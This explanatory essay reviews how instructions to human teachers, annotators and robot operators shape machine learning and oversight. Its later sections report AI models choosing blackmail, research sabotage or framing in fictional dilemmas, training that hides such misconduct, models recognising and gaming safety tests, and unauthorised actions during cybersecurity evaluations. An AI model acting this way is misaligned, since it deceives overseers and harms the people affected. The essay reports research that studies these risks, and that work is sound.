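People seem to benefit slightly from knowing that someone is teaching them. When new observers watched the tile paths, Ho and colleagues found that this knowledge had an effect equivalent to raising accuracy from 75 to 77 per cent.

The knowledge also seemed to help about equally whether the path came from a teacher or a player. Given the theorem, one would expect a gain with teachers and a loss with players, but the researchers found no reliable interaction of that kind. Perhaps the effect was too small to detect. Human observers may also be able to discount the idea of teaching when a path plainly isn't a lesson, rather than applying a fixed formula. Either way, the observers' success does not vindicate the pedagogic learner that failed on the same paths.

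The best evidence for pedagogic learners comes from a different task. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) had 48 people teach patterns to two robots by placing coloured symbols on a grid. After each symbol, the robot displayed its best guess at the whole pattern. The literal robot accepted any pattern that fitted the symbols so far, while the pedagogic robot inferred which pattern a helpful teacher would have been trying to convey. People communicated more efficiently with the pedagogic robot, although it was built without any data from human teachers.

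In a smaller game from the same paper, a teacher wants to convey a line segment on a row of four cells, and reveals that the second cell is filled and then that the third is. Four segments fit: the middle two cells, the first three, the last three, and all four. A literal learner gives each a probability of 25 per cent. The pedagogic learner gives the middle two 31 per cent, more than any other segment, because a teacher with a longer segment in mind might well have revealed one of its ends.

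Several differences could explain why this learner succeeded and the one on the tiles did not. A symbol on the grid only informs the robot, so people could not go back to just doing the task instead of teaching. The instructions also asked for a few strategically placed symbols. Most importantly, people saw the robot's guess after every symbol, so they could correct a wrong inference at once and learn what kind of example worked. The people on the tiles were teaching an imagined human partner and never saw a guess.

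Remarks in a later study suggest that people do adapt in this way. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023), people taught text patterns to similar programs. Of 15 participants who could give both matching and non-matching strings, ten felt that the literal program needed more non-matching strings to rule out wrong guesses, while the pedagogic one needed few or none. The literal robot in the grid study, however, was a weak comparison because it had no preference for simple patterns. A literal learner with sensible starting beliefs might have closed some of the gap.

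### Programs that teach programs

The largest gains come from artificial teachers. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, simulated two robots that arrange three blocks, with 35 possible goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are together, the blue one is further away, and the teacher wants blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block to the pair, the goal could be to put it near either the green block or the red one. The teacher can avoid this ambiguity by moving the green block to the blue one instead.

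The researchers trained pedagogic teachers by rewarding them whenever they could infer their goal from their own demonstration. In situations chosen because one demonstration could serve two goals, these teachers gave ambiguous demonstrations 9 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for ordinary teachers. The researchers also trained some learners in a similar way on their own movements. Each score in the table is the share of goals a learner inferred correctly multiplied by the share it could then reach.

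| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Literal teacher, self-trained learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogic teacher, self-trained learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, the best pair scored four times as high as the worst. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the self-trained learner "pragmatic", but it is not a pedagogic learner in Milli and Dragan's sense, because it has no model of the teacher. Because it has no such model, it improved so much even with literal teachers. The experiment is good evidence that unambiguous demonstrations help and that learners benefit from practice at inferring goals, but it doesn't test the assumption that a teacher is trying to inform the learner.

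*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) tests a learner that assumes it is being taught. A teacher draws two balls from a box that contains mostly purple ones, and certain combinations achieve certain goals. If the learner sees five demonstrations in a row that would be unusual for random draws, it concludes that purple balls don't matter. This learner did best with a pedagogic teacher.

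Results from simulated teachers cannot establish what will happen with people. A learner that uses Bayes' rule with the correct model of its teacher makes the best possible use of the evidence, so its success is almost mathematically certain when a program generates the lessons from that same model. These simulations assume that people resemble the model, which is still an open question. Milli and Dragan's work shows the risk of relying on this assumption, since the pedagogic learner had an advantage with simulated teachers but not with real ones.

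### Robots that find the gaps and ask

In two studies from 2026, robots look for what the teaching left unclear and ask about it, instead of relying on a general theory of how people teach. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who moves a robot's arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations fit both explanations equally well.

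The robot compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a demonstrator attends to that feature or ignores it. It then names the features that seem neglected, says it is uncertain how to handle them, and asks for more demonstrations with those features in mind. Finally, it weights the new demonstrations heavily as evidence about the named features and lightly as evidence about everything else, and does the reverse with the original ones.

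Twelve people taught a real robot arm in this way. They also gave it demonstrations without guidance and, separately, after watching it carry out what it had learned so far. On a scale where the worst and best paths are 1 point apart, the learned reward's score rose by 0.021 with the explanations, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot.

The improvement depended on the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the learned reward worse, by 0.017. People who heard that the robot was unsure about the laptop were apparently less careful about the other goals, and a learner that treated all demonstrations alike would infer that those goals mattered less to them. An instruction can therefore distort what a robot learns unless the robot accounts for it. However, when Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting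 to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The study is too small to determine how much the explanations improved the demonstrations themselves.

A second system, described in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), asks easier questions. The robot shows two paths and asks which one the person prefers. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then asks mainly about the neglected features. In simulation, it scored 13.0 per cent higher than a standard question-asking method after five questions, and 30.8 per cent higher in the most favourable case.

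In a study with 12 people, starting from these corrected beliefs improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature to focus on. Doing both improved it by more than the sum of the separate gains. These explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. A related problem appeared in the simulations. When only one feature was unclear, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about the laptop alone contain no information about how to balance the laptop against the coffee.

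In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which feature was unclear and told participants about all four goals beforehand. The results therefore show how well people respond to a correct question, but not how often the robot would ask one or what would happen if people hadn't settled their own priorities.

A learner can also show the teacher what it already knows. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, had 101 people teach a simulated robot to set a table, taking turns with a hidden second teacher. In some blocks, the robot began each of the person's turns by showing a pair of arrangements, chosen to correct the person's likely misconceptions about what it knew. Showing these pairs brought the robot's final reward function closer to the true one than showing nothing did, but the effect was small (0.30 standard deviations).

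### What instruction might change

Milli and Dragan's results suggest a use for teaching guidance that its designers have not tested. If a pedagogic learner fails partly because only some people teach, instructions could lead more of them to do so. Guidance written to match the learner's model of teachers could also reduce the departures from that model that Milli and Dragan were unable to identify. Their simulations show what could be gained if people followed the model exactly.

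People would probably not follow the guidance exactly. Most of the guided teachers in Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment departed from a four-step procedure, often without reporting any trouble with it. A pedagogic learner that assumed its teachers had followed the guidance could become confident in the wrong conclusion. Guidance may also help a literal learner just as much, in which case the pedagogic one would still have no advantage.

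None of these studies measures whether instructing demonstrators makes the pedagogic learner perform better. The first study by Merker and colleagues comes closest, because it pairs an instruction with a learner that assumes people followed it. But that assumption concerns only which features people attended to, not whether they chose their movements to be informative. Pu and colleagues gave everyone the same request for strategic examples, so their results can't show what effect the request had. To test this directly, researchers could reuse the coloured tiles, teach half of the demonstrators the strategy that the pedagogic learner assumes, ask the other half simply to show which colours are safe, and run both learners on both sets of paths.

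## What working data collection shows

Companies and laboratories that collect training data already instruct the people who supply it. For language models, they mostly explain what counts as a good answer, while for robots they increasingly explain which behaviour to demonstrate, such as recovering from a mistake. Only the robot instructions are teaching guidance of the kind tested in the controlled trials, but both affect what a machine learns.

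### The instructions behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT was an early family of language models that OpenAI trained with human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people who write or judge training data. They wrote example answers to users' requests and ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same request. The researchers then used the rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

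To choose the annotators, the researchers labelled some examples themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They aimed for 75 per cent agreement but didn't apply this cut-off strictly. They then trained the people they hired, gave them written instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

The instructions for the final evaluations defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and gave examples of each. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, a truthful answer should reject the premise and not just say that the reason is unclear. The instructions also allowed annotators to prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful, but not on a high-stakes subject such as medical advice.

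For the training data, however, OpenAI had told annotators to put helpfulness first. If a user asked for a fake product review, the same annotator might have ranked a convincing fake above a refusal during training and below it in the final evaluation, without changing their opinion of fake reviews. A learner that took both rankings as the annotator's own preferences would be wrong about at least one of them.

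Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases. They also mention the influence of the annotators and of the customers whose requests they used.

To test whether InstructGPT had merely learned its annotators' tastes, "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" used a second group who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test. The new annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They also agreed with each other on 77 per cent of comparisons, compared with 73 per cent for the screened annotators, so screening can't explain the agreement. Shared instructions might explain some of it, but nobody compared answers given without instructions, so we can't tell how much.

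Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain knowledge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Rewarding humility is sensible for hard questions, but the model seems to have learned to hedge on easy ones too. The researchers didn't test their explanation by removing the instruction.

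### Newer guidelines

OpenAI publishes a long statement of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. According to RTInsights' *OpenAI’s New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, the company intended the first version as guidelines for researchers and annotators, and based parts of it on earlier internal documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company trains its models to follow these principles, but that the public version may leave out some details. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document the company's formal framework for model behaviour. These publications make the goals of training easier to inspect, but they don't show what annotators read or how their managers corrected them.

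The chip company NVIDIA has published much more of its method. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, along with the guidelines. Annotators rated each answer for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They then compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a short justification.

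Two outside companies recruited and managed the annotators. Scale AI's annotators mostly rated one answer "better" than the other, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. Translated's annotators also worked on different requests, which may have been easier and so led to answers of more similar quality. If training was the cause, an algorithm that uses the strength of each judgement would treat the effect of that training as a real difference between the answers.

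### Three roles for an annotator

Whether an instruction distorts the data depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three such roles. In extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. In evidence, they tell the designers facts or community views that the designers don't know. In authority, they decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, and the designers accept that decision as a reason to act even if they disagree with it.

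Each role calls for different annotators and different questions. The table follows Coyne's recommendations, with evidence split into its two forms:

| Role | Who should annotate | Example of a question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Someone has misjudged what the designers want |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | Someone is mistaken |
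| Evidence about opinions | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Opinion is divided |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | There is a conflict to settle fairly |

An annotator's role affects whether a guideline is useful. NVIDIA asked annotators comparing answers that contained computer code to assess whether the code had enough comments, which are notes explaining what it does. Suppose, using invented figures, that without this guideline 40 per cent of programmers would prefer the commented version of a short program, and that with it 80 per cent would. If NVIDIA wants its models to write comments, the guideline has worked, and the other 20 per cent of judgements are errors. But if it wants to find out whether programmers like comments,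 the judgements are poor evidence because they mostly reflect its own request.

The way NVIDIA processed the judgements also suits extension better than it suits gathering evidence about opinions. NVIDIA collected three to five judgements of each pair, kept the three that agreed most and averaged them. If three annotators gave the commented program a score of 2 and two gave it −2, this method would discard the two negative scores and record a 2. The average of all five would be 0.4, which rounds to no preference. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among annotators, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they attribute it partly to this filtering, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the annotators agreed to begin with.

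Instructions can also improve evidence. NVIDIA encouraged annotators to check factual claims with a search engine, which helps them find the right answer without being told what it is.

Instructions can go as far as asking people to ignore their own taste. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes an evaluation in which workers were paid one cent per comparison to choose between two answers according to a "preference vector" that gave helpfulness and verbosity equal weights of 0.7071. Their choices could measure whether an answer fitted these weights, but not whether anyone would want it.

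Coyne places InstructGPT mainly under extension, because of the researchers' own statement and how they selected annotators. Coyne also criticises the request to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, since annotators might not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own idea of these words. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose full instructions defined each word at length. All 19 annotators who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. The instruction for borderline cases is a better example of mixed roles. After giving annotators a long list of the designers' rules, OpenAI invited them to use their own preferences by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

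One of Coyne's examples of the evidence role is a 2022 Anthropic project, which let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) gives an agreement rate of 63 per cent for Anthropic's annotators. This is lower than OpenAI's rate, which isn't necessarily a fault if the aim is to learn what different people think. But Anthropic discussed hard cases with its annotators in a shared channel, which Coyne thinks diluted their independent judgement.

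Coyne recommends collecting separate data for separate questions. Designers could use extension for a model's tone, evidence for factual accuracy, and authority for whether it should take sides in political controversies. People who gave up money to make an AI fairer in effect claimed authority that they had not been given. Separate data would cost more, but it would let designers give detailed instructions about tone without influencing what people report about facts or public opinion.

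### Operators who record recoveries

People who demonstrate tasks to robots by remote control usually try to do them cleanly. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found that only 3.68 per cent of the episodes included a recovery from a mistake. A robot trained to imitate such data has few examples of what to do after something goes wrong.

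Hu and colleagues first trained a two-armed robot on ordinary demonstrations, then let it attempt the task while an operator watched. When failure seemed imminent, the operator took over and followed two rules:

1. Move the robot back to a familiar position before completing the current step.
2. End the episode after that step, without continuing to the rest of the task.

To help with the first rule, a coloured overlay on the camera picture marked where the robot's grippers had spent the most time in earlier demonstrations.

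Going back undoes some progress, but it is usually easier than completing the step from an awkward position. Returning a hanger to somewhere above a shirt doesn't require the precision needed to get the collar onto it. A robot that can reliably go back can also try again. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of working, the robot will succeed within three attempts 87.5 per cent of the time.

With five hours of data, the robot hung a shirt successfully in 78.3 per cent of trials. An earlier project had reached 75.0 per cent with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations. The two projects used different robots and models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. In their own laboratory, Hu and colleagues found that the method matched the performance of ordinary demonstrations with at most half as much data. However, they also trained on recordings of the robot completing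 tasks without help and didn't count these towards the human effort, so part of the advantage may come from this extra data.

The best evidence about the first rule comes from a simulated assembly task. Operators recorded three to ten times as much forward progress as recovery without the rule, but only one to two times as much with it. The instruction changed what people demonstrated, which a success rate alone could not have shown. In the same task, robots learned better when operators followed the second rule than when they followed neither rule.

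Showing robots more recoveries is not always better, because they can learn how to recover without learning when they need to. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compared corrections that operators made after a robot's mistake with corrections they made before one. In ten successful episodes from each of 12 combinations of task and amount of data, robots trained on the late corrections made 214 unnecessary recoveries, while those trained on the early ones made 21. This resembles over-imitation, except that the recoveries had served a purpose in the original demonstrations.

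Hu and colleagues advise against asking operators to stage a mistake and then recover from it, even though this would be simpler, because staged mistakes may not resemble the ones a particular robot makes. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) avoids the problem by putting a simulated robot into recorded failures and asking operators to finish the task from there. *EgoRecovery* (2026) does use staged failures, but people recover from them with their own hands while a camera records their view. This produced over ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as remote control. Robots that learned from this data recovered better than robots that had only robot recordings, so staged mistakes may be worth using when they yield data this quickly.

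The benefit may also shrink as the robot improves. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a robotics competition, used coding agents to write scripts for recovering from simulated failures. The resulting data raised the success rate for turning on a radio from about 50 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent. Human corrections also helped with individual tasks, but with longer training the main model closed most of the gap without either kind of data. In exploratory tests, an AI model called Astra solved every short recovery task it was given, so people may not have to supply all such demonstrations in future.

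### A second person who disturbs the scene

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Collection*, had one person operate a robot to put a piece of fruit on a plate while a second person made the task harder. The second person moved or turned the fruit when the gripper came within 15 centimetres of it. They also moved the plate, and sometimes changed the instruction after the robot picked up the fruit, for example by naming a different plate.

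The researchers trained the same model on 80 of these episodes or on 120 ordinary ones. The two sets contained similar numbers of video frames, 96,000 and 90,000. These are the average success rates at the standard table height, with ten trials for each part of the task:

| Test | Ordinary data | Disturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit near the centre of the table | 93% | 100% |
| Fruit anywhere on the table | 0% | 100% |
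| Someone moves the fruit or the plate during the task | 0% | 88% |

In a combined test that also included changes of instruction, the rates were 24 and 89 per cent. A model trained on a fifth of the disturbed data reached 65 per cent.

The first two rows suggest that more varied fruit positions could explain much of the difference. The ordinary demonstrations had the fruit near the centre, while the disturbed ones had it all over the table and at different heights. A single operator could have varied the starting positions without anyone interfering. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, so their results show that the full procedure worked, but not that the disturbances were necessary.

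They report that both methods took about the same time per frame, 46 to 47 milliseconds including labelling, but this leaves out the second person's time. Counting both people for the full length of each episode raises the time for the disturbed data to 79 milliseconds per frame. Even then, collecting a fifth of that data would have taken much less human time than collecting all the ordinary demonstrations.

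The value of varied data may also depend on the learner. When Huang and colleagues tried the method with a smaller model on another robot, the robot became more robust in general but sometimes moved back and forth without grasping the object. They think the model may have been too small to learn so many different responses.

### What the instruction itself contributed

Working projects rarely change only the instruction, because they aim to build a better system. In 85 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's, but OpenAI had selected and trained its annotators as well as instructing them. The judges had instructions too, so their preference partly measures how well the model satisfied those instructions. Lodoen and Orchard cite a related warning that a dataset creator's instructions can influence annotators and make a model appear better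 than it is.

Differences between operators can also be mistaken for an effect of instruction. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different levels of experience corrected a robot that was learning to hang up mugs. In the first round, one person controlled the robot 35 per cent of the time and the other two about 16 per cent each. If only that person had received a new instruction, it might have seemed to double the amount of correction. Random assignment would solve this, as it did in the experiment with questions written to fool a language model.

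Even a clear rise in success would not show that a robot had inferred the right goal. The robots trained by Hu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues clone behaviour, so they can benefit from recoveries without inferring what the recoveries are for. The same recordings could confuse a literal learner that infers rewards. Suppose it initially considers two goals equally likely, putting the shirt on the hanger and putting it back on the table. Under either goal, a step in the right direction is worth one point more than a step in the wrong one, and the noise parameter is 1. Three steps towards the hanger raise the probability it assigns to the hanger goal to 95 per cent. One step back and two forward raise it to only 73 per cent, and one back and one forward leave it at 50 per cent.

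The first rule in Hu and colleagues' method produces roughly these proportions of recovery and progress. A reward learner could avoid the confusion if it accounted for the instruction to go back first, much as the robot that asked about the laptop had to account for its own request. Recordings would then need to include the instruction the operator was following at each moment, as well as the movements.

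## Risks for oversight

Failing to store the teachers' instructions with the recordings can confuse a learner. It can also weaken oversight, because people who later want to check or correct the machine won't know what its teachers were trying to do. There are five risks to oversight. The instructions may become a second statement of the goal that few people review. A learner may wrongly treat an omission from the lesson as informative. Testers may overlook the same things the teachers did. A machine that learns a lot from one action may be easy to mislead. A machine may learn to behave well only in situations that look like lessons. Researchers have measured this last risk in language models, though not with human demonstrators. The evidence for the other four is indirect or consists of calculations.

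### A second specification of the goal

A company's instructions to annotators and robot operators affect which behaviour enters the training data, so a mistake in them can become a mistake in what the machine pursues. Yet these instructions look like an administrative detail, and reviewers are drawn to the company's published principles instead. Coyne lists the wording of instructions among the main design decisions in RLHF and observes that technical reports often justify such decisions only partly or not at all. Coyne also cites survey research in which tiny changes to a question substantially changed people's answers. Someone who has the data but not the instructions therefore can't tell how much of it reflects the annotators' own judgement.

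The best evidence that unseen instructions matter comes from an experiment in which an AI wrote the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar opportunities reduced this to 15 per cent.

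The researchers then had an AI write new examples, with instructions that included being open about its uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. Training on the new examples reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. The AI always declined in both sets of examples, so a reviewer who checked only its actions would have found no difference between them. A careful reader could have noticed that the answers written under instruction contained more reasoning about ethics, but would not have seen the instructions that produced it. These instructions helped, but harmful ones would also have been missing from the data.

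Written principles can also change what a model learns from the same examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of principles before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values if the principles differed. Models usually aren't trained on the instructions given to human teachers, so the study is weaker evidence about those instructions. But it shows that reviewing the examples alone may not be enough to predict what a model will learn.

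Uninstructed teachers also have assumptions, which nobody can read. It seems that written instructions could therefore make a machine's goal easier to inspect, provided that designers publish them along with any informal corrections. OpenAI's annotators, for instance, took difficult cases to a shared chat room, and the answers they got there were also instructions.

### When an accidental gap looks deliberate

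A learner that expects teaching treats what the teacher leaves out as information. Suppose a robot is learning to cook, and it starts out 50 per cent sure that its owner cares about turning pan handles away from the edge of the stove. It assumes that an owner who cares would demonstrate this in 95 per cent of lessons, and that one who doesn't care never would. After a lesson that doesn't include the handles, the robot is 95 per cent sure that its owner doesn't care about them. If owners who care forget to demonstrate this in 40 per cent of lessons, the robot should be only 71 per cent sure.

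The difference matters for oversight because many robots ask for help only when they are uncertain. A robot that asks whenever it is less than 90 per cent sure would ask about the handles at 71 per cent but not at 95. The owner, who doesn't know the lesson had a gap, may discover the mistake only when somebody knocks a pan off the stove.

Experiments have measured this kind of inference in children, who explored a toy less after an adult taught them one of its functions. The claim that machines make the same inference still rests on argument rather than experiments.

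Designers can reduce the risk by giving the learner a realistic rate of forgetting. With the correct figure of 40 per cent, the cooking robot reaches the right belief and asks its question. Finding that figure is difficult because it requires watching people teach when their wishes are already known from another source. Instructing teachers to show everything that matters may lower the rate, but designers shouldn't assume it falls to zero, since teachers don't always follow their instructions. The owner could also tell the robot that the lesson is probably incomplete, even without remembering the handles. Children kept exploring when the adult broke off the lesson, and a robot could respond to such a remark in the same way.

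### Tests by the people who taught

People who follow the same instructions to teach a robot and to test it are likely to miss the same things both times. Imagine that the instructions for the cooking robot don't mention children. In one kitchen situation out of ten, a child is near the stove, and the robot always handles this badly. It succeeds in 98 per cent of the other situations. Testers who work from the instructions set up kitchens without children and report a success rate of 98 per cent, although the true rate is 88 per cent. Hiring more of these testers would reduce the random error in their estimate without bringing it closer to the true rate. A tester who picked 30 situations at random from ordinary homes would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one with a child near the stove.

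This risk has been argued for but not measured, because the trials of teaching guidance didn't compare testers who knew the teaching instructions with testers who didn't. The nearest evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who selected training examples with the program that scored Claude's answers during RLHF. Training on these examples worked even less well than training on examples selected only because the AI had declined to misbehave. The researchers believe that the scoring program, much like Claude, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas. Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, while in the dilemmas it acted on its own and used software tools. If the researchers are right, the program couldn't help correct Claude's judgment in these cases because it had the same weakness.

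The usual ways of validating human annotations don't remove the problem either. Coyne describes two, comparing annotators' labels with one another and comparing them with the designers' own. Annotators who all follow an instruction that omits children will agree with one another and with the designers who forgot to mention children.

It is still useful to have some testers use the teaching instructions, to find out whether the machine learned what its teachers meant to teach. If every tester applied their own standard, a low score could mean either that the teaching had failed or that the testers wanted something else. Designers need both kinds of test and should report the scores separately.

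### A machine that one action can redirect

Lazarski and Fisac argue that pedagogic robots are easier to correct than literal ones, but the same property makes them easier to mislead. In their block game, suppose the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the person wants the low shape, and the person then puts a block at the side. A literal robot's belief can rise to 33 per cent at most. Their formulas give very different results for a pedagogic robot, depending on how much noise it expects in people's choices:

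| Noise the robot expects | Belief in the low shape after one block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 95% |

The robot builds the low shape once its belief passes 50 per cent, so the designer's choice of threshold determines whether a single block is enough to change what it builds.

Lazarski and Fisac also examine a robot that starts with a belief of only 1 per cent in the low shape. If it expects people to be sufficiently consistent, one block makes it almost certain of the low shape, while the same block can't raise a literal robot's belief above 2 per cent. This greatly helps an owner whom the robot has misunderstood. But if the robot's 99 per cent belief in the tall shape came from months of watching the owner, a guest who puts down one block without thinking could overturn it.

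The model assumes that the person and the robot share a reward function. By definition, the robot should help with whatever the person wants, so the model can't represent a person with bad intentions. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, which shows that some people will teach a machine badly on purpose. It doesn't show that a pedagogic learner would have been easier to corrupt than a literal one, so the evidence for that risk consists of calculations.

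A robot nobody can redirect, as the literal one in the block game sometimes is, would arguably be worse, but designers don't have to choose between these extremes. They could let a single action determine what the robot does now but not change what it has learned about its owner, or have the robot ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible. Lazarski and Fisac mention another safeguard: a robot that sees an action that makes no sense under any of its possible goals, such as a block placed far away from the others, would typically become less confident and take no action. This would catch some careless teaching, but not a clear signal for the wrong goal.

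### Good behaviour that depends on the lesson

Teaching demonstrations often look different from ordinary life. The table is tidy, the camera is on, and someone is moving slowly and looking at the robot. A system that has seen the right behaviour only under these conditions may learn to produce it only then. People who test the system in similar conditions will conclude that it has learned to behave this way in general.

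In experiments on Claude, Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct in a test to about 1 per cent by training on more examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas like those in the test. But this training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The researchers warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

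A different set of examples, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma and had no decision of its own to make, carried over better. It was about a twenty-eighth as large, yet it reduced misconduct in the test just as much, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial to this result. An AI had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right can teach more than demonstrating it, and that doing both works best.

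They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the story gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. They think that under another name the model partly reverted to what it had learned from fiction about AIs before its safety training.

All of this evidence comes from training data that researchers designed and AI models largely wrote, not from demonstrations by people. It shows that a system can learn the right behaviour too narrowly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when people teach. The audits also covered a limited range of situations, and the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

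Greater variety may help. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to some of the training conversations and varied the background instructions. The tools did not help with the user's request, yet the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved slightly faster. Designers who work with human teachers could try recording some lessons in untidy rooms, or with nobody looking at the robot, though it is unclear whether this would have the same effect.

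### Models that recognise a test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

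The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes the institute's findings on whether models recognise tests. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising evaluations to nearly matching American models within a few months.

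Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, though one would expect them to do better there if they behaved well only when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation shifted its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect one shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong objective.

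A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems to contradict this. It describes a task with a tempting improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. But the line reveals both that the task is a test and what the test measures, so it may have worked by disclosing the objective, as in the experiments by Hsu and Arnesen. The post reports a few days' work with one change to one prompt, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

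Tests are still useful despite these problems. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) followed an incident in which models took unauthorised actions during the institute's own cybersecurity tests. Some models say they are in a simulation even when people are really using them. The institute therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as unreal. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised deserves less weight.

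### Checking the effect of an instruction

Designers can guard against these mechanisms with precautions that take little effort. They can publish the instructions, including later corrections, and store with each recording the version that the teacher received. They can also leave some people, chosen at random, uninstructed. Some testers should be people who have never seen the instructions, and they should choose their own test situations. Designers should also record the assumptions about teachers built into the learning algorithm, such as whether teachers are literal or pedagogic and how noisy their demonstrations are.

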